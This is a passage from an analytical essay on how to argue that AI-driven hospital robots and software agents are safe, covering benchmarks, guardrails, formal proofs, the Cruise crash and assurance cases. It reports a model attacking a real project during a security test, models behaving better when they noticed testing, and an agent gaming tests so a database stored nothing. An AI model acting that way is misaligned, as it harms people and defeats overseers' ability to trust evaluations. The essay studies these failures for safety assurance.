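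In tests of long tasks, this pair of models had a failure rate of 22%. Wrong plans or instructions accounted for 9 percentage points, failed movements for another 9, and ending a step too early or too late for the remaining 4. These were failures to do the task, not injuries. But if the hospital robot misjudges the end of a step, it can drive away from a patient who is leaning on it.

The team also searches for faults automatically. One model generates an attack, the robot's model responds, and a third model evaluates the response. In one example, the attack was a request to point to a packet of salt and vinegar crisps in a scene that had only jalapeño ones. The robot's model pointed to the jalapeño packet, an error that could poison someone if a hospital robot made it with medicines.

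Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the latest orchestrator stops a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. On its safety page, Google DeepMind says that stopping for people is still a research feature and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. A hospital that put this model in charge of delivering medicines would probably breach that condition.

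### Testing whether models recognise danger

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests leading models with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark. One part of the benchmark is based on injury reports collected by US emergency departments. An AI model turned the reports into short scenarios, such as a three-year-old putting one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and proposed an action for a robot. Human raters supplied the correct answers. Other parts use generated videos of accidents, and images of objects with a rule about what the robot can handle.

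| What the model had to do | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct on average |
| Judge whether the possible injury is highly severe | 88.7% correct on average |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | Within 0.5 s of the human answer in 56% of videos for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
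| Point only to objects that satisfy the robot's limits | Broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The averages are for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Scores were highest for describing a danger in writing and lower for judging what to do about it. Scores for recognising risks were also lower when the models watched the danger develop on video instead of reading about it, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally did worse than large ones.

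Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by 0.75 s on average. In that time, the hospital robot travels 0.75 m at full speed, which is more than its stopping distance. A model with errors that large might help decide whether a task is dangerous, but it should not be used to control braking.

The benchmark is probably easier than a hospital ward in one respect, because Jindal and colleagues removed cases on which the human raters disagreed so that each question had a clear answer. A ward has many unclear cases, such as a patient who may be reaching for the robot or may be about to fall. Google's models generated the scenarios, images and videos, which could have favoured Gemini.

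Newer models do better, although the published text gives few comparable figures. Blockchain News' *Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Safety Breakthrough* relays Google DeepMind's April 2026 claim that ER 1.6 was 10% better at detecting injury risks in videos. In July, Hansen and Xu reported that ER 2 outperformed ER 1.6 and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They also tested whether ER 2 could find the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was right 91.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.96 s, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.5 m.

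The July release introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which comes closer to testing what an agent does. Parada explains that it measures whether the orchestrator refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain. *ARC* (2026), which proposes a scheme for governing robots, objects that the benchmark tests a model without certifying the whole system or settling what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *ARC* is promoting its own solution, but the objection is sound, because the hospital could not tell from a high score whether its robots may enter the children's ward.

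### Guardrails outside the model, or safety inside it

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that robots need separate components to check what the model does. They divide safety into three kinds:

- *Action safety* means staying within physical limits, such as those on force and distance.
- *Decision safety* means choosing actions that make sense in context. A robot can put a soft toy on a hot stove without breaking any limit on its movements.
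- *Human-centred safety* means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time.

A single mechanism is unlikely to provide all three. A physical safety filter cannot assess the danger of handing over a knife, and a model that can may be too slow to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the robot's perception, planning and control, with two gates that can intervene. The decision gate screens plans and sends rejected ones back to the planner. The action gate monitors motor commands at runtime.

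Suppose a patient asks the hospital robot to fetch the jug from the next bed. The decision gate rejects the plan because she is due for surgery and must not drink beforehand, so the robot asks a nurse instead. If the gate has no record of the surgery and approves the plan, the action gate still keeps the robot from running into anyone on the way, but it does not stop the patient from drinking.

Researchers have built parts of such a system. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several, including Safety Chip, which checks proposed actions against rules about the order of events and makes the planner replan if an action breaks one. RoboSafe also takes recent actions into account. CORE identifies unsafe regions in what the robot sees and filters the robot's movements accordingly.

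Kim and colleagues object to relying on training mainly because nothing outside the trained model would stop a dangerous action when the model makes a mistake. Serious accidents are also rare in training data, so the model has few chances to learn from them. Engineers can also update a separate module without altering the model when the requirements change.

However, there is good evidence that training helps. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on just 200 examples of images with rules about what the robot could handle. They taught it to list the objects, mark which ones satisfied the rule, and then answer. Further training penalised it for pointing at a forbidden object. The resulting model broke the rules less often than any major model tested, with no significant loss of pointing accuracy and with reasoning half as long.

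Developers can also give a model written principles. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* describes a way to generate such principles from real-world data, including hospital injury reports. The highest alignment rate it reports is 84.3%, meaning that roughly one answer in six did not match the desired one.

The argument for separate modules is strongest for action safety, because engineers can prove that a simple program will enforce a speed limit whatever the model proposes. A decision gate usually has to be another learned model, since it must interpret the plan. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gates built on language models can hallucinate and that people can manipulate them. Engineers can test such a gate separately but cannot prove that its judgements are correct.

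A decision gate can also cause many false alarms. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the gate blocks 90% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones. For every dangerous request it blocks, it will block about 555 harmless ones. Nurses would soon stop taking the blocks seriously. The gate has to become more accurate, which again means better training. Training the planner to propose fewer dangerous plans would not fix the problem, because almost all the blocked requests are harmless.

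The hospital should therefore both keep the physical limits outside the model and train the planner and the decision gate as well as it can. Neither approach firmly guarantees human-centred safety, so the hospital would also have to ask patients and staff how they experience the robots.

### What carries over to software agents

Software agents can do harm by deleting records, sending messages or giving bad advice. Some of the methods for robots also work well here, and limits on actions may work even better than they do in robots. If an assistant can read a hospital's surgery list but has no permission to change it, the model cannot alter an operation, whatever its reasoning. The permission check is ordinary software that engineers can verify, and it is much simpler than detecting a person in a corridor, as a robot must.

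Staged release also applies to these agents. The hospital could first run the assistant on copies of old records, then let it propose changes for staff to approve, and finally let it make minor changes by itself. Monitoring is easier in some ways, because a computer can record every message and tool call. But someone has to spot the wrong answers among thousands of plausible ones, and a patient may follow bad advice before anybody reads the log.

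A proof that an agent keeps a safe distance can assume that nobody walks faster than 1.6 m/s, but there is no comparable limit on how strongly an agent's advice might affect a frightened patient. The sentence "you can go home now" may help one patient and endanger another. Restricting the assistant to approved answers would reduce the risk, but it would also remove most of the reason for using a general-purpose model.

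Stopping is not always a safe fallback either. An agent that stops while moving records between two systems could leave a patient's penicillin allergy out of both. Database engineers can prevent this by making the whole change take effect at once or not at all, but there is no similar solution for an email that the agent has already sent.

Statistical testing is harder because failures may not be independent. Robots in a fleet mostly encounter separate hazards, but a single assistant may answer every patient in a hospital. If it has the fasting rule wrong for a new drug, it could repeat the mistake to everyone who takes that drug. A million correct answers about other drugs would provide little evidence about whether its answers on the new drug are correct.

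### Recognising harm and avoiding it

Most of the ASIMOV-2.0 questions test whether a model can recognise danger, but a model that does may still choose the dangerous action. Dennis and colleagues ruled this out for their small consequence engine with an exhaustive search, but such a search is impossible for a foundation model.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute says that no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

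The test ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so it does not measure how often the model would behave this way for ordinary users. It still shows that a good score on questions about harm is weak evidence of how an agent will act. The hospital's planner might correctly answer 99% of questions about patients leaning on robots, but that score would not establish any limit on how often it drives a robot away from a patient who is leaning on it, because in the corridor its task is to finish a delivery, not to answer a question about the patient.

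Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often stated that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore occur only under test conditions. This is a new problem for assurance, because brakes work the same way whether or not an engineer is watching. The calculation behind the requirement of 3 million injury-free robot-hours assumes that the robots will behave in service as they did in the trial.

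One proposal is to adapt workplace safety practices for agents. People, too, do things they know are dangerous, so dangerous workplaces require set procedures as well as knowledge. Electricians lock a switch in the off position before working on a circuit, and nurses get a colleague to check certain medicines. An agent could similarly be required to stop when something unexpected happens, state what could go wrong before an action it cannot undo, and get a second opinion.

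These habits are worth copying, but they may work less well for agents. An electrician who skips the lock risks his life, and a nurse who skips the check may lose her job, but an agent faces neither consequence. It could also learn to write a convincing statement of the risks and then take the action anyway. Software that blocks an action until somebody approves it is therefore a much stronger safeguard than a rule that the agent should wait for approval.

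### Safety arguments for the most capable models

Developers of frontier models have begun to publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use. Broadly, they can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that its training has made it unlikely to try. Each argument needs different evidence and holds for a different length of time.

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing aims that people did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this conclusion in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's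 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An argument that an agent is safe because its capabilities are limited can be sound, just as a toy car is safe because it is too light to hurt anyone. But the argument stops holding when the model improves, and developers are working hard to improve their models. It also does little to rule out everyday injuries, because a model that could not cause a catastrophe could easily tell a patient to drink before surgery.

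Critics object that safety cases for frontier models follow the format of safety engineering but lack its substance. A frontier developer may have test results and a diagram linking them to a claim of safety, but no defined operating domain and no reliable way to estimate a rate of harm from the scores. The BIG argument, a template for AI safety cases, tries to connect claims about a model to the whole system and its setting.

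This criticism is largely right, though it is partly a criticism of the technology. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, so its developer cannot write the kind of safety case that a railway can. The hospital can get much closer because it knows its wards, its patients and the permissions it gives each agent. To do so, it needs the developer's evidence about the model, including results the developer would rather not publish.

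## Why separate guarantees do not add up to safety

The hospital's engineers could have a proof that the robot stops before any contact, a monitor that enforces the distance it needs to stop, good test results for the touch sensor, and a planner that answers most questions about danger correctly. All of this evidence could be sound, and a robot could still break a patient's hip. The hospital's claim is about people on the wards, but each piece of evidence covers only a model, a component or a test.

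### From the model to the ward

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out what must be true before a result about a model applies to a real machine:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the data and other material engineers used to design or check the system, w is the real system, e is its environment, and u is all four together. Ĝ is the guarantee about the model, A is the set of assumptions, G is the guarantee about the real system, and ⊨ means "satisfies". In words, if the model satisfies Ĝ and the assumptions hold, the real system satisfies G.

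For the hospital robot, Ĝ could be the theorem that the modelled robot is at rest before any contact. The theorem applies on the ward only if, among other things:

1. nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s
2. the sensors detect everyone before they come within 1.87 m
3. the measured positions are accurate to within the allowance
4. the robot reacts within 0.2 s
5. the brakes slow it by at least 2 m/s².

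If a child runs at the robot, the first assumption fails and the formula gives no answer.

Engineers can check an assumption only if someone has written it down. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published from 2014 to 2024. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 topics. More than half of the labels (53.8%) concerned the model, such as its structure or how well it fits the machine. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%, and human behaviour less than 6%. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting performance guarantees.

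The figure for human behaviour should be treated with caution because the survey left out research on human-machine interaction, where such assumptions should be most common. The figure for sensing and perception is better evidence, though some researchers may have built these assumptions into their models or cut them to save space. Li and colleagues single out one paper that states its sensing assumption exactly: at most k of any m consecutive measurements may be missing. The hospital could write its own version, such as "at most one of any ten consecutive scans misses the person", and test it in a corridor.

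### Two gaps that a proof cannot close

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons why software that passes every check can still behave badly. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what is written down and what people want, as seen earlier in the dressing robot's requirements. The *model gap* is the difference between the world as engineers modelled it and the world in which the system works.

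The main example is an AI agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the database six times faster, and it passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored anything. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recomputed each one on request. There was a requirement gap because nobody had written that a database must store what its users give it. There was also a model gap because real users' data do not follow a pattern. Testing with random values would narrow the model gap but leave the requirement unwritten, and writing the requirement would not make the test data more realistic.

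Krentsel and colleagues also describe an *evaluation gap*, in which a program breaks a written requirement in a situation that the model includes, usually because no test covered that situation. A sound proof closes this gap, but it does not narrow the requirement gap or the model gap, because it starts from the requirements and the model.

For example, suppose the hospital's engineers prove that the robot stops "upon" losing track of a person, but use the formula that allowed it to move off again one step later. The proof would be correct, but the robot could drive on without knowing where the person is. Or suppose the corridor is wet from mopping and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². It then needs 0.7 m to stop instead of 0.45 m, even though every step of the proof is correct.

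Engineers can narrow both gaps, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that engineers can't generally show that either is closed. People often recognise bad behaviour without being able to state the rule it breaks, and they change their minds about what they want after using a system. Asking them to judge every possible situation in advance would require a complete description of the world, which the model lacks.

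### A bound on the chance of harm

Consider one encounter between a robot and a person. If the person comes to harm, exactly one of the following is true:

- a property failed even though every assumption held
- at least one assumption failed
- every assumption and every property held, and the harm came by a route that no property covers.

The chance of harm therefore cannot exceed the sum of three chances:

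P(harm) ≤ P(a property fails and all assumptions hold) + P(an assumption fails) + P(harm by an uncovered route)

If a proof is correct, the property it proves cannot fail while its assumptions hold. The chance that at least one assumption fails is at most the sum of the individual chances of failure, whether or not the failures are independent.

Suppose each of the robot's five assumptions fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters, which would be a good record for a sensor in a crowded corridor. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 5 in 10,000, or 1 in 2,000. A ward with 200 encounters a day could therefore see a failure about every ten days.

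The hospital's claim allows the whole fleet one serious injury per million robot-hours, or about one every 1,000 days. Assumptions could fail 100 times as often as that on this ward alone. To support the claim, the engineers also have to show that fewer than one in 100 of these failures leads to a serious injury, because at one in 100 this ward would use up the allowance for the entire hospital.

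The bound is not an estimate of risk, because it counts every failed assumption as if it injured someone. Most failures are harmless. For example, a visitor may walk towards the robot at 1.8 m/s but turn into a side room before reaching it. The sum also counts an encounter more than once if several assumptions fail in it. If all five always failed together, a failure would occur every 50 days instead of every 10.

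Proving more can make the bound worse. Suppose the engineers prove that the robot never starts to move while somebody is touching it, and the proof relies on a touch sensor that fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters. An assumption may now fail about every eight days, although the robot has not changed and is no more dangerous than before. The new proof covers one more route to harm, in which a patient leaning on the robot falls when it drives off. But the engineers may have had no figure for that route, so the calculation does not include this benefit.

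The chance of harm by a route that none of the guarantees covers is the hardest to quantify. Such harm includes the fall of the patient on crutches who flinches, and harm from any hazard that nobody has thought of. The only evidence about this chance comes from the search for hazards and from accidents and near misses. An engineer who leaves it out has bounded only the chance that certain properties fail, and people can be harmed even when those properties hold.

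### Properties that conflict

If engineers prove two properties of a robot in the same model, the modeled robot has both. Conflicts arise when they prove the properties in different models, or under assumptions that cannot all be true at once.

Suppose one team proves that the robot never moves while somebody is touching it, using a model of a handover with no traffic. Another team proves that the robot always clears the doorway of an operating theatre within ten seconds of a bed approaching, using a model in which nobody touches it. Then a patient grips the robot for balance in that doorway as porters arrive with an emergency case. The robot may make her fall if it moves and will delay the operation if it stays. Each proof is correct for its own model, but no action satisfies both properties in this situation.

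Stopping can also protect one person and endanger another. Suppose a robot moving at 1.0 m/s brakes for a child while a porter pushes a bed 0.4 m behind it at the same speed. The robot stops 0.25 m after its brakes come on, which leaves the porter 0.65 m. He takes 0.5 s to react and then slows at 2 m/s², so he needs 0.75 m. The bed hits the stationary robot at about 0.6 m/s, which could hurt a patient in it. If the robot braked more gently to avoid this collision, it might hit the child.

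Engineers can decide which property takes priority only after they notice the conflict. The dressing robot described earlier had 117 requirements, which makes 6,786 pairs to check, and some conflicts involve three or more requirements. Software can search for contradictions among written requirements, but it cannot find a conflict that depends on a porter who is missing from every model.

Some guarantees do combine. In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) proves a rule for building a safe system from safe parts, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified it. The parts form a hierarchy, and a joint step goes ahead only if every part involved allows it and it meets the conditions set for the group. If each part meets its own obligations, the whole system meets the overall specification. A hospital could use such a rule to prevent two robots from entering a narrow corridor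 from opposite ends and blocking it.

The guarantee covers only specified properties, and Gopinath notes that engineers would still have to prove that the real system and its effects match the model. The rule works by withholding permission, which is possible with robots but not with a child running down a corridor.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from an external investigation that Cruise commissioned.

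The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side at a green light. A woman was crossing the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

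Krentsel and colleagues' two gaps help to sort out what went wrong at each step.

| What the car did | Gap |
|---|---|
| It sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be clear in time | Requirement gap: missing a pedestrian is not enough, since Californian law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise protect her |
| It predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but did not consider that they might collide | Model gap: the car's model left out collisions between other road users |
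| It lost track of her after the Nissan hit her, and braked only about a quarter of a second before impact | Model gap: the car relied on being able to track anyone nearby |
| It stopped after hitting her | None: this was the right response |
| It classified the collision as a side impact | Model gap: the car's picture of the collision was wrong, partly because its own body hid her from the lidar |
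| It pulled over, as designed | Requirement gap: the rule did not make the car stay still when somebody might be underneath |
| It kept moving although a camera could see her legs | Model gap: the car did not recognise them as belonging to a trapped person |

The investigation found no hardware or software failure. The Cruise car would not have hit the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead. After it ran over her, its worst decision was to pull over, which it was designed to do. Cruise could have correctly proved that its cars always begin to pull over when the software reports a side impact, and the car would still have dragged her.

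Pulling over keeps a stopped car from blocking the road. Cruise was already in dispute with the city over cars that had interfered with emergency responders. The rule to pull over could therefore protect people who needed a clear road while endangering anyone under the car. Engineers call the stopped state that the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available.

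A check unrelated to recognising people limited the harm. The woman's body made a wheel spin, the software detected that the car was not moving properly, and the car slowed to a halt. Without this check, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. This is an argument for having some checks that do not depend on how the agent perceives the people around it.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars the following month. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the regulator's summary of its investigation, Cruise said that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that Cruise could also have prevented the dragging with a simpler rule that a car that hits a pedestrian must not move until remote staff confirm that it is safe. To follow that rule, the car only has to detect that it may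 have hit someone, not work out what kind of collision it has had.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers believe that proof could cover far more of the world than it does now. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It would have three components: a *world model* that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that checks the system against the specification in the world model. The guarantee could be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or a proven limit on the probability that it does.

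They accept that nobody can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. Instead, the world model can contain a set of actions each person might take, without saying how likely each one is, and the verifier has to check them all. The assumption that nobody on the ward walks faster than 1.6 m/s similarly allows any walking speed up to that limit without saying how likely each speed is.

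*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes further and calls proof the only path to safely controlled AI at or beyond human level, because even the most intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that refuses to run a program unless it carries a proof that it meets the required specification, and drones that will not fly without a proof of safety. An AI could find the proofs, and people could check them with little computation and without trusting the AI. The whole argument depends on their view that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems".

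One objection is that such verification is impossible in principle. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) used Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, to show that no program can correctly decide for every possible agent whether it will keep to a given set of rules. In an online discussion of a later critique, Omohundro gave the usual reply that engineers do not need to verify every possible program, because they can design their own to be easy to verify.

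This reply is convincing, and Jilk's own paper supports it. Jilk accepts that people can prove things about particular agents, and suggests a "governor" that checks each action before the agent takes it, much like a runtime monitor. More recently, Young proved in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This result is also about the hardest cases, and chip designers routinely use software to solve problems of the same class.

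Designers often make verification manageable by proving properties of only a small decision-making module, as Dennis and colleagues did with their consequence engine. Jilk's better argument is that this verifies intentions instead of outcomes. The Cruise car illustrates the problem, since pulling over would have been reasonable if the collision had been a side impact. Jilk concedes that the approach is useful in narrow, regulated domains, and a hospital ward is closer to those than to the open-ended world of a general AI.

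### How much of the world a proof can cover

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. In one of Dickson's examples, engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software faults account for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

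Dickson also doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats from AI. To prove that a new virus is harmless, for example, researchers would have to simulate its effects on the human body over several years. In 2022, they could barely simulate a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a proof, a buyer could not easily tell whether a given machine matched the one in the proof.

These arguments count more against Tegmark and Omohundro than against Dalrymple and colleagues, because Dickson assumes that advocates promise a failure rate of zero, while Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a proven limit on the probability of failure. One reader of Dickson's essay objected that a DNA synthesis machine could provably refuse to make certain known pathogens, which requires no simulation of a body. That property is useful, but it does not cover pathogens missing from the list.

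Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This would be an improvement, since the papers in Li and colleagues' survey seldom stated their assumptions about perception. But an explicit assumption can still be false. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

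If the hospital treats each encounter as a step and sets ε at 1 in 2,000, the property is at least 90% likely to hold for a day of 200 encounters. Over 30 such days, the guaranteed minimum falls to 5%. The true probability may be much higher, but the proof provides no evidence that it is.

Ammann, another advocate, replies that a model can be right without being exact (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*). For example, a model may correctly predict that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Engineers call such a model a *sound overapproximation* because it includes everything that could happen, along with some things that could not.

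An assumed limit on how fast people move is hard to make both sound and useful. On the ward, a limit of 1.6 m/s is useful but not sound, since children run at 3 m/s. A limit of 12 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters, would be sound for anyone on foot, but the robot would then have to keep almost 9 m from everybody and could not make its deliveries.

Ammann suggests that developers can get around this by verifying a system for a short period at a time, or by adding a monitor that switches to a more cautious backup when the world no longer matches the model. Both would help in the hospital, but neither would protect the visitor who steps out of a doorway 0.3 m ahead.

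Harm through words is harder still because it has no equivalent of a top speed. A critic responding to Ammann's reply asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and no advocate has yet given a method. Until one does, a proof could show that the hospital's robot gives only approved answers, but it could not rule out that one of those answers would lead a frightened patient to get out of bed.

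In the discussion with Omohundro, another critic made a similar point about software. Programmers can prove that a program does what they want, and even that attackers cannot make it do otherwise. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's computer, because the proof would have to account for faults that nobody has found. Guarantees can therefore leave some routes to harm uncovered even when there are no people or physics to model.

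The two sides also disagreed about how much AI would help. Dickson expected AI to help find proofs, but to help model the world only when it was too late. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, and that forecast was right. This ability makes the evaluation gap much easier to close, but it does not by itself establish whether the requirements and the model are right.

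Safeguarded AI, the advocates' largest research programme, has changed course partly because of AI progress. The programme, funded by the British research agency ARIA, had planned to pay for a team to develop specialised AI for its methods. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. Computer security suits proof well because much of what engineers need to model is other software.

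The programme's latest plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, moves £18 million into tools for modelling and verification. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must understand and check carefully. The plan also lists as an open problem how to show that a proof is about the system in question and not another, which was one of Dickson's objections.

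The critics have also conceded some points. Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much of the world anyone can model soundly. For the hospital, an AI that could prove the braking rules in a minute would save the engineers months of work, time they could spend measuring how often people on the wards move faster than 1.6 m/s.

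## Writing and reviewing the assurance case

An assurance case joins the proofs, measurements and test results into one argument. It should let someone who doubts the robots are safe find the exact step they disagree with. For the hospital fleet, that might be the step from a proof about a modelled robot to a claim about the real one, or the assumption that the engineers have found all the hazards.

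### Two notations

Engineers can write an assurance case as ordinary prose, but readers easily lose track of a long argument. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Seventeen had used a structured notation, and one of them said it gave each piece of evidence a place in the argument instead of leaving it somewhere in hundreds of pages of documents.

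In the *claims–arguments–evidence* form, engineers write each claim as a statement that is either true or false, such as "the brakes slow the robot by at least 2 m/s²", and explain how evidence or smaller claims support it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of templates at the safety consultancy Adelard, use five kinds of step that came from a study of real safety cases:

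- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, such as a model of the robot.
- *Concretion* makes a vague term exact, for example by defining "serious injury" as one that needs more than first aid.
- *Calculation or proof* derives a claim from others, for example by adding up injury rates.
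- *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim directly to a test report or other evidence.

Each step in the argument can have a *side claim* that explains why the step is valid. For example, when engineers split a claim by hazard, the side claim is that the list of hazards is complete.

The other main form is *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), a type of diagram that the University of York developed in the 1990s. It shows claims as goals, argument steps as strategies and evidence as solutions, and has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. The two forms can express the same argument. Adelard, which sells software for drawing these diagrams, defines a GSN assumption as a proposition without support in the argument, so engineers who put "nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s" in that symbol record it without committing to check it. The hospital would do better to write its assumptions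 as claims, each with its own evidence.

### A fragment for the hospital robots

The fragment below uses invented figures and covers the limit on serious injuries. The hospital's promises about fairness between groups and about further precautions would need their own branches.

- Claim 1: The robots cause serious injury no more than once per million robot-hours.
  - Context: 100 robots move at up to 1.0 m/s on the dry corridors of the adult wards.
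  - Strategy: Divide the limit among the hazards.
  - Claim 2: Collisions with moving robots cause at most 0.4 serious injuries per million robot-hours.
    - Claim 2.1: In the model, the robot is at rest before any contact. Evidence: a proof.
    - Claim 2.2: At least one of the proof's assumptions fails in no more than 1 of 10,000 encounters. Evidence: measurements on the wards.
    - Claim 2.3: No more than 1 in 1,000 of these failures causes a serious injury. Evidence: simulated collisions and medical records.
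    - Claim 2.4: Each robot has no more than four encounters an hour. Evidence: the robots' logs.
  - Claim 3: Robots that drive off while somebody is leaning on them cause at most 0.2.
  - Claim 4: All the other hazards on the list together cause at most 0.2.
  - Claim 5: Hazards that nobody has found yet cause at most 0.2.

The four shares add up to the limit of one. The figure in Claim 2 comes from the claims below it. A million robot-hours contain up to 4 million encounters. An assumption fails in up to 400 of them, and 1 in 1,000 of those failures causes a serious injury.

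Claim 2.2 turns the proof's five assumptions into claims about the wards, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim about the wards | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Recordings of the corridors at all hours, including during emergencies |
| The sensors detect everyone before they come within 1.87 m | Separate cameras, because the robot's own log omits the people it missed |
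| The measured positions are accurate to within the allowance | Comparison with known positions in crowded corridors |
| The robot reacts within 0.2 s | Timing tests with its computer under full load |
| The brakes slow it by at least 2 m/s² | Brake tests with the heaviest load and worn wheels on every type of floor |

If the five share the allowance equally, each may fail in no more than 1 of 50,000 encounters. To show this with 95% confidence, the engineers need 150,000 encounters without a failure, or about five weeks of recordings from the whole fleet. The claim about walking speed would probably fail on the first day, when a nurse hurried to an emergency. The engineers would then have to change the robots as well as the argument. If the robots were limited to 0.5 m/s, they could stop before a person 1.81 m away reached them, even if that person were moving at 3 m/s, but deliveries would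 take longer. A running child could still get hurt by hitting a stationary robot, which is a risk for Claim 4.

With the guesses used earlier for the leaning hazard, including a touch sensor that misses one leaning patient in 50, the robots would cause two serious injuries per million robot-hours, ten times the share in Claim 3. To meet the claim, the design would need a sensor that misses no more than one leaning patient in 500.

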